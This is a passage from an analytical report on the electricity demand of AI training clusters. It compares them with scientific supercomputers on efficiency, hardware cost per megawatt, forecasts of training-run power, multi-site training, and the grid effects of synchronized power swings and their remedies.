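Machines lose little efficiency as they get larger. JUPITER Booster uses the same server platform and family of Nvidia chips as KAIROS and draws about 340 times as much power, but its efficiency of 63 gigaFLOP/s per watt is only 14% lower.

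### Why 64-bit and 16-bit efficiency can't be compared directly

Summit achieves 15 gigaFLOP/s per watt on the 64-bit benchmark and 266 by the 16-bit measure that Pilz and colleagues use for AI machines. The second figure is 18 times as high, even though it includes cooling power and the first doesn't. Most of the difference comes from the lower precision, and some from using theoretical peak speed instead of a measured score.

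No single factor can convert one measure to the other, because some chips gain more from lower precision than others. The HPL-MxP benchmark, which does most of its work at lower precision, shows how much the gains vary. The speeds used for the table come from TOP500, which doesn't list power for HPL-MxP, so both columns use the power from the 64-bit run.

| Machine | 64-bit HPL (gigaFLOP/s per watt) | Mixed-precision HPL-MxP (gigaFLOP/s per watt) |
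|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 61 | 562 |
| Frontier | 55 | 463 |
| LineShine | 52 | 188 |
| Aurora | 26 | 300 |

El Capitan is only 17% more efficient than LineShine in 64-bit arithmetic but three times as efficient in mixed precision. LineShine is twice as efficient as Aurora in 64-bit arithmetic but much less efficient in mixed precision. A laboratory that mainly runs simulations and one that mainly trains AI models could reasonably disagree about whether LineShine or Aurora wastes more electricity.

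Comparing across precisions would also give the wrong answer about AI clusters. At 16-bit precision, El Capitan delivers roughly 890 gigaFLOP/s per watt, a third more than Colossus's 660. This estimate assumes that El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's 16-bit speed and that its facility would need about 49 MW at peak, by the method of Pilz and colleagues. Using El Capitan's 64-bit figure of 61 gigaFLOP/s per watt instead would make Colossus look eleven times as efficient.

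### What the owners spent

A machine's power can also be broken down by money:

power = hardware spending / hardware cost per megawatt

Pilz and colleagues estimate the hardware cost and facility power of the fastest AI machines. These are their figures, in 2025 dollars, with the cost per megawatt worked out from them:

| Machine | Hardware cost | Power | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | $200 million | 13 MW | $15 million |
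| Frontier | $600 million | 40 MW | $15 million |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | $900 million | 40 MW | $23 million |
| Colossus | $7 billion | 300 MW | $23 million |

From Summit to Colossus, spending rose 35-fold and the cost per megawatt rose by half, so power rose 23-fold. The costs are rough estimates, and Pilz and colleagues expect about one in ten to be wrong by more than a factor of three. National laboratories also get large discounts, reportedly close to 50% on Summit's GPUs, which may explain why the government machines look cheaper. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a 35-fold difference.

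With equal budgets, the two kinds of machine would have needed similar amounts of power. The $7 billion spent on Colossus would have bought almost twelve machines like El Capitan, which cost about $600 million. Together they would have drawn about 350 MW, slightly more than Colossus.

Public budgets grew slowly. ASCI White cost $110 million, or about $206 million in 2025 dollars. El Capitan cost about three times that 24 years later, an increase of less than 5% a year, while hardware costs for the leading AI machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Recent public contracts are still of similar size. AMD is developing two machines under a $1 billion deal with the US Department of Energy (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

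Power grew faster than public budgets because each dollar now buys hardware that draws more electricity. ASCI White cost about $69 million per megawatt in 2025 dollars, and El Capitan cost about $20 million. El Capitan draws ten times as much power because total spending tripled while the cost per megawatt fell by more than two thirds.

AI spending may come to limit scientific machines as well. 翁 expects laboratories and AI companies to compete harder for the same equipment. If that raises prices, a laboratory with a fixed budget will get a smaller machine that draws less power.

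### Whether efficiency itself leads to larger machines

Some people argue that better efficiency increases total power use because it makes computing cheaper, so people buy more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect. In the classic example, William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. If the same applied to computing, better chips would be one cause of gigawatt sites.

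Electricity is too small a share of the cost for lower electricity bills alone to explain rising power use. At about $1 million per megawatt-year, Colossus would use $1.5 billion of electricity in five years at full power, compared with $7 billion for hardware. Halving the electricity needed for each computation would therefore lower the total cost by about 9%. Power use would rise only if the owner responded to that saving by more than doubling the computing it bought.

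Including buildings strengthens the argument, because a more efficient cluster also needs less cooling and electrical equipment. Pilz and colleagues estimate that a data center costs about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $3 billion for a 300 MW site. At that price, halving the power per computation would save about 20% of the total cost. Demand for computation would still have to more than double for total power use to rise, which is possible for a company that expects large profits from better models but unlikely for a laboratory with a fixed budget.

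The history of scientific machines also counts against a strong version of the view that efficiency gains drove up power. Their efficiency doubled about every year between 2000 and 2008 while their power stayed flat, and their power began to rise when efficiency gains slowed. After 2008, AI machines had similar efficiency gains to scientific ones, but their power grew far more quickly.

A weaker version of this argument is more plausible. New chips improve performance per dollar as well as performance per watt. The speed of the leading AI machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their cost by a factor of 1.9, so the price of a given speed fell by about a quarter each year. Without that fall in price, fewer companies could have afforded to train the models that attracted the later investment. Colossus would have needed about 740 MW at Summit's efficiency, and its owner might well have built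 a smaller machine.

Chips became cheaper and more efficient while AI products became more valuable, so these records can't show how much each change contributed to the growth of AI clusters. Supercomputing laboratories could also buy cheaper computing, but their budgets grew slowly, and they used the gains mostly to get faster machines. AI companies had similar gains and also multiplied their spending.

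## What one training run draws, in total and from second to second

A training run produces one model, and its size is usually given as its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, without "per second". The power a run needs depends on its training compute and three other quantities:

power = training compute / (duration × utilization × peak FLOP/s per watt)

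Dividing training compute by duration gives the speed at which the cluster has to work. Chips never sustain their peak speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed they achieve, so dividing the required speed by utilization gives the rated peak speed the cluster needs. Dividing that by performance per watt gives the power.

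### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), at 40% utilization, on hardware with a peak of 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt:

5 × 10²⁶ / 8.64 × 10⁶ = 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s achieved

5.8 × 10¹⁹ / 0.40 = 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak

1.45 × 10²⁰ / 6.7 × 10¹¹ = 2.2 × 10⁸ W, or about 220 MW

The performance per watt in this example is close to that of Colossus in 16-bit arithmetic. The performance per watt is based on facility power, so the 220 MW includes cooling. The cluster would need about 146,000 H100s. If it drew full power for all 2,400 hours, it would use about 520 GWh, 40% more than LineShine would in a year at full power.

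Changing one quantity at a time shows which ones affect power and which affect energy:

| Case | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 216 MW | 518 GWh |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 108 MW | 518 GWh |
| 30% utilization instead of 40% | 288 MW | 691 GWh |
| Twice the performance per watt, as with 8-bit arithmetic | 108 MW | 259 GWh |

A training run given twice as much time needs half as many chips to do the same work, so it draws half the power but uses the same energy. Better utilization or efficiency lowers both power and energy.

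Most large runs achieve 30–40% utilization, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation for the power industry. The chips can draw a larger share of their rated power than that, because moving data and waiting briefly for it also take power. The H100 server at Brookhaven, for example, drew close to its maximum while training a language model.

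Performance per watt depends partly on the power limit the owner sets for each chip. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each of which can draw up to 1,200 W. Before installing them, Meta projected that a limit of 1,000 W would slow each chip by 5% while cutting its power by 17%. The saved power would run more chips, so the whole site would train about 9% faster. Meta planned for 960 W and raised the limit to 1,020 W after measuring the racks in use.

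### Real runs

For Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, the formula gives a power draw of 146 MW. This uses EPRI's figures of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training compute and perhaps 120 days for duration, and assumes 40% utilization and Colossus's performance per watt. The run used at least 100,000 H100s in a cluster with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. This close match is weak support for the formula because Epoch AI probably estimated the training compute from the number of chips and the duration.

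Training Grok 3 took about 20 times as much computation as training GPT-4, which EPRI says used a cluster drawing 22 MW. Grok 3's cluster drew only about seven times as much power, because the run was roughly a quarter longer and the cluster did about 2.3 times as much useful arithmetic per watt.

Some capable models need far less power to train. EPRI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with around 3 MW, about what ASCI White drew in 2000. V3 matched or beat the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family on standard tests with about a tenth of the training compute. At the end of 2024, tens of megawatts or less was still enough to train some good models, but no longer enough for the largest runs.

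### Why a site's power overstates a run's

To find the tenfold gap between the largest company clusters and the largest known training runs, Pilz and colleagues calculated the speed each run required as in the example above, also at 40% utilization. Where a developer hadn't published a run's duration, they estimated it from the trend for other large models. They then compared the required speed with that of the fastest company cluster at the time the run probably began.

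The comparison uses each cluster's speed in its fastest number format, so a 16-bit run that filled an H100 cluster would still appear to need only half of it. It also leaves out the experiments that developers run before the final training, and any large run whose details a company kept secret. The true gap is probably well below tenfold.

A training run can take up nearly a whole cluster. Colossus had 100,000 H100s when Grok 3's run began, and the run used at least that many. Dividing a site's power by ten would badly underestimate what such a run draws, though most runs draw less than the site's full power. Even a tenth of the 1,246 MW estimated for Colossus 2 is 125 MW, three times what LineShine draws.

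The performance needed for the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the performance of the largest company clusters grew by a factor of 3.0. This difference is not statistically significant, so the gap between runs and clusters may not be closing. Site power can therefore be a reasonable guide to how fast the power of training runs is growing, though it is a poor guide to the power of any one run.

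Companies have reason to own more capacity than their largest training run needs, because they also use it for experiments and inference, which is the use of finished models to answer requests. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. The split varies by company. According to a press report that EPRI cites, OpenAI planned to spend $3 billion on computing for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research in 2024.

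Amazon's Indiana campus can reportedly support a single very large training run, but Amazon can use it for smaller models or inference if it doesn't need a run that large. When a run ends after a few months, the site usually keeps drawing power for other work because the chips are too expensive to leave idle.

### The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast

EPRI's white paper forecasts that the largest single training run will need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The method turns the formula for a run's power into one for yearly growth:

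growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

Training compute has recently grown by a factor of about 4 a year, training duration by 1.26 and efficiency by 1.4, so power would grow by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.3 a year. This roughly matches the factor of 2.2 a year estimated from the power of actual runs since 2018.

For the future, the researchers chose a range for each factor:

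| Factor | Assumed yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6 to 4.9 times |
| Run duration | 1.10 to 1.20 times |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33 to 1.52 times |

A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a random value from each range, calculated the result and repeated this many times. In the median result, power grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Combining the most extreme values in the table gives a wider range, from 2.0 to 3.4, but random draws rarely put all three factors at their extremes together.

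The range for 2030 also depends on where the forecast starts. The trend line reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, and five years of growth at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year would bring that to 4.1 to 16.4 GW. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would give 8 to 31 GW. The trend line seems the more sensible starting point, because a record run usually lies above the trend and the next one may not exceed the trend by as much.

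The forecast is higher than past trends alone would suggest, mainly because EPRI expects run durations to grow more slowly. The largest runs have been getting longer by around 50% a year, and those of a broader set of models by 26%. Many runs now last about 100 days. A company that trains for much longer risks losing to a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods and finishes at the same time. According to an earlier analysis that EPRI cites, this means no run should last more than 14 or 15 months. At 15% yearly growth, the middle of EPRI's range, runs would last 200 days by 2030.

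The next table shows how much each assumption affects the result. Each row starts from 80 MW and uses the middle of EPRI's ranges, except for the change listed.

| Change | Yearly growth in power | Largest run, early 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 times | 9.0 GW |
| Efficiency grows by only 33% a year | 2.7 times | 12.5 GW |
| Durations keep growing by 26% a year | 2.3 times | 5.7 GW |
| Training compute grows 3 times a year, not 4.2 | 1.8 times | 1.7 GW |

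Slower growth in training compute would lower the forecast most. EPRI considers a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s, because at the present rate individual clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The benefits of larger runs could also shrink, or developers could use more of their computing for inference. But EPRI found little sign that either was limiting training in 2025. DeepSeek's efficient models didn't lead American companies to cut their spending, and every large cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment that year.

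The simulation also leaves out how the three factors affect one another. If runs can't get longer, companies may build larger clusters to compensate, as the forecast assumes, or they may accept smaller runs. More efficient chips might reduce power use, or they might encourage developers to use more computation. The forecast doesn't model whether utilities could supply the power. Its upper end, 16 GW for one run, is more than 1% of the generating capacity of the United States.

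The largest gain in training efficiency may already have happened. The upper end of EPRI's range assumes that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training will double efficiency once before 2030. Epoch AI now believes most leading runs use 8-bit arithmetic, so much of that gain has probably come early. If so, power would grow more slowly than forecast at first and faster later.

The middle of this forecast matches the 9 GW that Pilz and colleagues project for the largest cluster in 2030, although EPRI starts from a smaller figure and assumes faster growth. Both forecasts can be right only if a single run by then uses nearly all of the largest cluster, or if companies spread runs over several sites.

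EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest training run in late November 2026 would draw roughly 360 to 600 MW. Colossus 2 alone had facility power of more than twice the upper figure by then, so existing sites could support a run of that size. It is harder to tell whether any company had started one, because developers rarely announce when a run begins.

### One run at several sites

A company can also train one model across several sites, so a run may need more power than any one site has. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site keeps a complete copy of the model and processes a share of every batch of training data. The sites then combine their results, update every copy in the same way, and begin the next batch.

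Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 across several metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that Google has built linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. Nvidia has tested training across sites with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

The same article analyzes a much larger hypothetical run, in which a model with 72 trillion parameters is trained using 10 GW spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect them. Finishing in 100 days would require updating the model about every five seconds, so the researchers looked for a network that could combine the results in a quarter of a second or less.

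Distance is a minor problem. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so a signal would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Sending the data would take longer. At 16 bits each, 72 trillion parameters come to 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, which a connection carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second would send in 0.19 seconds. Including travel time, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips did no useful work during the exchanges, the run would last at most five days longer.

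A connection that fast has 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the researchers estimate that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. They conclude that a power shortage at any one place is unlikely to slow AI much.

This calculation is theoretical, and the researchers doubt that these particular power plants would be available. They also expect companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find the power. A long network can fail in more places, needs permits from many local governments, and might not be able to carry the communication that future training methods need. However, smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid. In the United States, requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process.

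In this example, no site would need more than 800 MW for a 10 GW run. If companies split runs this way, a record of power at each site would miss most of the growth in training. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that by 2027 a leading run would need linked clusters drawing 5 GW. EPRI notes that this growth would be much faster than the historical trend and that Anthropic gave no concrete plan for building the clusters.

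### Why the power swings

The figures so far are peaks or averages, but a large run's power draw can rise and fall by a large fraction within a second. In each training step, every chip processes its share of a batch and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results over the network, and none can begin the next step until this exchange is complete.

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), including engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, report that a chip can draw close to its rated power while calculating and close to its idle power while exchanging data with other chips. The drop can come more than once a second or only every few tens of seconds, depending on the job. Developers try to overlap communication with calculation, but in most large runs the chips still spend some time waiting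 at the end of each step.

Longer interruptions occur when the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure. A fault can also stop the whole run, because the working chips can't continue without the results from the broken one. Ardestani and colleagues found that lowering the power limit on one server also reduced the power drawn by the rest of the job, because the other chips had to wait for the slower ones.

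The measurements from Brookhaven give a rough upper limit for these swings. An eight-chip H100 server there drew 1.86 kW when idle and up to 8.4 kW under load. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers. If they all went from full load to idle together, demand would fall by 82 MW, almost twice what LineShine draws. Real swings should be smaller, because some chips keep working during the exchange. Ardestani and colleagues also observed that chips and racks peak a few milliseconds apart, which makes the fastest changes less steep.

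### Whether this sets AI training apart

The Uptime Institute's *Electrical considerations with large AI compute* (2025) describes these swings as the main difference between AI training and other high-performance computing, noting that scientific machines also use GPUs, pack them densely and cool them with liquid. In most data centers, servers' power draw rises and falls at different times, so the changes largely cancel out, but in a training cluster the changes happen nearly in unison.

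Operators noticed difficulties with power fluctuations on fairly small AI clusters. Meta's paper on Llama 3 mentions them on a cluster of 24,000 H100s with 30 MW of IT capacity, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*. Published measurements for larger clusters rarely give the size of the swings in megawatts. Choukse and colleagues write of "tens or hundreds of megawatts" at scale, and Ardestani and colleagues of "substantial power swings", but neither group gives a measured figure for a particular site.

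Power swings are better documented for scientific machines. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyzes second-by-second power readings from all 4,626 of Summit's servers throughout 2020, covering more than 840,000 jobs. Summit's power could change by as much as 7 MW in less than a minute, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge center that ran the machine. Some large jobs repeatedly caused swings of several megawatts.

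Frontier's swings were larger and faster. A 2023 presentation from Oak Ridge National Laboratory shows several swings of more than 10 MW within about five minutes, each taking around five seconds. One cause of such swings is Cholla, a program that simulates the motion of gas in space. The presentation describes Cholla's power demand as "sharp and periodic" and attributes this to synchronized GPUs, which also cause the swings in AI training.

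| Machine | Swing | Share of machine's power | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | up to 7 MW | 54% of its 13 MW peak | under a minute | Measured |
| Frontier | over 10 MW | over 40% of its benchmark power | about 5 seconds | Measured |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | up to 82 MW | 78% of server power | a second or less | Calculated from one server |

AI training differs from scientific computing mainly in the size of its power swings. It also repeats them more persistently, since a training run goes through nearly the same cycle for months, while a scientific machine usually runs a changing mix of jobs. Uptime Institute is right that density and liquid cooling don't set AI training apart, but the Oak Ridge measurements show that scientific machines have synchronized swings too.

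A wide range of power over a month is weaker evidence of rapid swings. *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization*, a 2025 paper, shows Frontier's power ranging from about 2 MW to more than 20 MW in March 2023. Oak Ridge gives the whole system's idle power as about 6.8 MW, so part of the machine was probably switched off at the low points.

Supercomputer engineers had expected this problem. *Grid Accommodation of Dynamic HPC Demand*, written before the first exascale machines, predicted changes of up to 20 MW within 15 milliseconds. The swings in the Frontier presentation are smaller and much slower, though the readings could be too coarse to show faster ones. Even so, *Providing Thermal Stability for an Exascale Supercomputer*, a paper on Frontier's cooling, explains that a swing stresses components within seconds, while the main cooling loops take minutes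 to respond.

### What the swings do to the grid

Nvidia says that generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. If demand falls suddenly, they briefly produce more electricity than anyone is using. The voltage may then change for other customers, causing effects such as flickering lights.

Repeated swings in power can do more harm than a single one because of resonance. Small pushes at the right moments can build up a large movement, as when someone pushes a child on a playground swing. Parts of the grid also have natural rhythms, which Choukse and colleagues divide into three ranges, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

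| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of the grid, connected by long power lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or close to each other |
| About 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | The shaft of a turbine and generator, which twists back and forth |

In the paper's recording of a large H100 training job, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. That band overlaps with the two lower ranges. The paper also warns of damage to turbine shafts, but by its figures shafts respond at 7 Hz and above. Abrupt changes in power also contain some higher frequencies, so the risk to shafts is real but probably smaller than the risk of oscillations across the grid.

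Such oscillations can travel far, as an accident in January 2019 showed. A faulty power plant in Florida caused a regular disturbance of about 200 MW, which continued until operators disconnected the plant. No serious disruption resulted, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could cause a bigger disturbance.

Spreading a run over several sites wouldn't necessarily smooth its power draw, because the sites would still pause together. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, the sites exchange results about once every five seconds (0.2 Hz), which is within the frequency range in which distant parts of a grid can oscillate. The pauses would be short, and developers might avoid them by continuing other work during the exchange.

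Utilities can limit how many megawatts a site's demand rises or falls per second, how far it varies over short periods, and how much of the variation occurs at dangerous frequencies. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites a May 2026 guideline by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, on the risks of large new loads.

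### Remedies and their costs

The quickest remedy is to give the chips useless work whenever they would otherwise wait. Microsoft's Firefly checks each chip's activity about a thousand times a second and starts multiplying matrices on the chip when activity drops. Firefly slows training by less than 5%, but its monitoring uses a considerable number of CPU cores. It also shares resources with the training program, so a fault in one can crash the other.

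Meta chose filler work that runs all the time and backs off when it detects that training needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that it slows training by less than 3% and removed the training-related power swings on a cluster spanning a whole site. The filler can draw nearly 800 W per chip. If training paused on all 83,000 chips at once, the filler would draw up to 66 MW, more than LineShine draws at full load. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which the company adopted because it could test it quickly on its existing machines.

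Nvidia built power smoothing into the GB200. The operator can limit how quickly a chip's power rises and falls, set a minimum power, and hold the chip at that minimum for a while after the work stops. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their recorded training job and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%. A run that would otherwise use 400 GWh would use 42 GWh more, which would cost about $4 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and could run LineShine for six weeks.

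Smoothing in the chip can't meet the strictest limits on its own. The minimum power draw can't be set above 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so each chip's power can still vary by 20% of its rating. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the operator would need additional smoothing outside the chip.

The feature also wears out, though accounts differ on how fast. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle says it lasts one to two years, depending on use, and doesn't consider it a practical long-term solution. Neither account is neutral, since Oracle was explaining why it had chosen software and Nvidia engineers helped write the more favourable one.

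Batteries or capacitors waste much less energy. They charge while the chips wait and release power while the chips calculate, which can lower the site's peak demand. Choukse and colleagues favour placing them in each rack, where they protect the rest of the building's electrical equipment from the swings. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built and tested a 10 kW prototype of such a system at Stanford University (*EasyRider*, 2026). The system needs no changes to the training software, but a single rack of current AI chips can draw several times 10 kW.

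Storage suits short swings in power but is expensive for long ones. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster alternated between full load and idle every second, with a swing of 82 MW. Keeping its demand constant would require the storage to supply 41 MW for one second at a time, or about 11 kWh. If the run stopped suddenly and the utility wanted demand to fall evenly over ten minutes, the storage would have to absorb an average of 41 MW for that time, or 6,800 kWh, 600 times as much.

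Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using energy storage in the racks for the constant short swings in power and the chips' own controls for starting and stopping. They also propose a monitoring system that would slow or disconnect part of the load if dangerous oscillations still appeared. Letting chips continue without waiting for one another could avoid much of the problem, but training methods that do this have so far tended to produce less accurate models or take longer to reach the same result.

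## How AI training sites compare with ordinary data centers

An ordinary data center needs about as much power as a leading scientific supercomputer, and far less than a new AI site. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data center at around 10–25 MW and a large AI-focused one at 100 MW or more. The ten fastest supercomputers on the 2026 TOP500 list average about 22 MW, and most are in or near the range for conventional data centers.

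The IEA's figures describe typical sites, but the largest general-purpose sites are much bigger. Meta (2025) writes that one of its data center buildings typically has power in the low tens of megawatts, and that it usually puts five or more identical buildings in one place. Such a campus can need well over 100 MW.

Some of Meta's campuses had reached that size before the AI boom. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) lists the electricity each site used from 2020 to 2024. In 2020, the campus in Altoona, Iowa, used 980,000 MWh, an average of 112 MW, and the one in Fort Worth, Texas, averaged 107 MW. If Altoona's average was 60–80% of its capacity, its capacity was about 140 to 190 MW.

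AI probably accounted for little of this. Meta's first AI clusters had about 4,000 GPUs, and a cluster of that size would have needed around 4 MW with the chips of the time. General-purpose campuses therefore passed 100 MW at least four years before Colossus did, and in 2020 Altoona drew more than twice as much power as LineShine draws now.

An ordinary data center campus can also hold a large AI cluster. Meta emptied five working data centers within months and filled them with a single cluster of 129,000 H100s, nearly two thirds as many chips as Colossus had in 2025. If each server drew the power Latif and colleagues measured, and network and storage added 14%, the cluster would draw about 154 MW, or 31 MW per building. That fits Meta's description of its ordinary buildings, so the conversion probably needed little or no extra electrical capacity.

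### The campus that became Prometheus

Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, began as a conventional data center in 2017 and is now part of Prometheus, one of the largest AI sites. Epoch AI estimated that the conversion would take the site from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, according to the property news outlet GlobeSt, but both figures now look too high.

According to Meta's data, its New Albany campus used 793,000 MWh in 2023, an average of 91 MW. In 2024 the average fell to 59 MW, possibly because Meta was clearing space for AI hardware. The reported 319 MW can therefore only be a capacity, and even then it is hard to explain. According to *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, in the newsletter measuredai, the campus has five traditional buildings. At 31 MW each, they would total about 155 MW, half the reported figure. The estimate may have included nearby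 buildings that Meta leases.

*Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI's record of the site, no longer includes the 319 MW figure. The record, updated in October 2026, starts from zero AI hardware and lists 76 MW of IT power in October 2025 and 368 MW three months later. By late November 2026, the whole facility needed an estimated 811 to 946 MW, 30–40% below the forecast GlobeSt reported.

Altoona is better evidence that ordinary campuses were already large, because its figure comes from the owner's electricity records. Those records support a capacity between 100 and 200 MW for the largest Meta campuses of 2020, but not 300 MW.

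### Racks and cooling

AI hardware uses far more power per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. In *From Chips to Grids*, a study for the European think tank interface, Nowicka (2026) gives 5–15 kW per rack in traditional data centers and 30–120 kW in AI clusters. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives similar figures of 10 kW for a common rack and over 100 kW for Nvidia's 72-chip rack. One megawatt of computing therefore fills about a hundred ordinary racks or ten of the densest AI racks.

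Ordinary data centers cool their racks with chilled air, but racks of 100 kW or more generally need liquid cooling. Nowicka writes that above about 30 kW per rack, air can't remove the heat fast enough. That limit isn't strict, since five air-cooled H100 servers in one rack at Brookhaven would draw about 42 kW at their measured peak.

Meta found a way to put liquid-cooled racks in buildings without liquid cooling. Two racks with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips together draw about 140 kW, and four adjacent racks hold equipment that transfers heat from the liquid to the room's air. The average across all six racks is 23 kW, not far above that of an ordinary rack. A building converted this way can use the same total power as before, with the computing concentrated in fewer racks.

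AI sites also spend a smaller share of their electricity on cooling and conversion losses than the average data center. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment in 2024 and 1.45 for all data centers.

Most of that gap probably comes from who runs the building. Meta's data centers already had an average PUE of 1.10 in 2020, when they did little AI work, and it has been 1.08 since 2022. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at efficient hyperscale sites, the very large ones that cloud and internet companies run, but over 30% at less efficient sites that companies run for their own use. A new Meta building for AI would have almost the same PUE as an ordinary Meta data center.

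### Backup power

Both kinds of site have batteries and generators in case the main supply fails. A training run could in principle do without them more easily than a payment system could, because it can resume from its last checkpoint. But an outage still idles chips worth billions of dollars. Epoch AI found 238 emergency diesel generators in the plans for one data center that Amazon is building for Anthropic.

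Sites that generate their own electricity need spare capacity in the main plant too. In its 2026 report on energy and AI, the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. According to measuredai, one of the gas plants serving Prometheus has 307.5 MW of turbines and engines to guarantee 200 MW, an excess of 54%.

### How hard the servers work

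A server's average power depends on how often it is busy and how much it draws when it isn't. Smith and colleagues calculate it like this:

average power = busy share × operating power + (1 − busy share) × idle power

The share of time a server is busy differs from a training run's utilization, because a server can be busy all day and still achieve only 40% of its peak FLOP/s.

The next table applies the formula to Smith and colleagues' main assumptions for 2030. They set the idle power of AI servers at 20% of the manufacturer's rating. Newkirk and colleagues found that H100 servers drew an average of at most 76% of their rated power during training, so this assumed idle power is about 26% of what a server draws under load.

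| Server | Busy share | Idle power, as a share of power under load | Average power, as a share of power under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server, training | 80% | 26% | 85% |
| AI server, answering requests | 20% | 26% | 41% |
| Ordinary server | 20% | 30% | 44% |

On these assumptions, an AI server that answers users' requests has about the same average load for its size as an ordinary web server. Both need enough capacity for the busiest hour and are mostly idle at other times. The same AI server would draw twice as much power if it were training.

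The assumptions come largely from interviews, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have few measurements to check them. Some industry experts told them that idle power in commercial AI sites could be as high as 50% of rated power, because operators keep servers more active so that they respond faster. A chip company's hardware architect supported the original assumption of 20%. At 50%, a server answering requests would average 73% of its full load and a training server 93%, so most of the difference between them would disappear.

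Whole AI sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, which is plausible for a mix of the two uses. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of their grid connections' capacity on average, because of spare equipment and maintenance. Owners also tend to request a large connection and fill the building with servers later.

Utilities have begun to charge for this unused capacity. In Ohio, the utility AEP bills large data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve. Meta has a temporary connection of 250 MW there, so it pays for at least 212 MW even in a month when it uses less.

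### Why unrelated jobs make a steady load

Fluctuations in the power drawn by unrelated jobs tend to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 servers run unrelated jobs, and each spends half its time at 200 W and half at 400 W. The average is 300 W per server, or 3 MW in total, and each server is always 100 W above or below its own average.

If the servers switch independently, most of these differences cancel. The typical variation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of servers:

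100 W × √10,000 = 10 kW

That is 0.3% of the total. If the same servers all switched together, the total would jump between 2 and 4 MW, which is 33% either side of the 3 MW midpoint. The servers in a training cluster come close to switching together in this way.

Real servers aren't fully independent, because people in one region tend to use the internet at the same times of day. The load on a general-purpose data center therefore still rises and falls, but over hours, which gives power plants much more time to respond than they have with an AI training site.

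### What AI sites share with supercomputers

Meta's engineers had to change how they built data centers when they began training large models. Through the 2000s and 2010s, internet companies bought cheap, unreliable hardware and wrote software to hide the failures. If a server broke while loading a page, another could repeat the request. But in a training run, one broken or slow chip can hold up the entire cluster.

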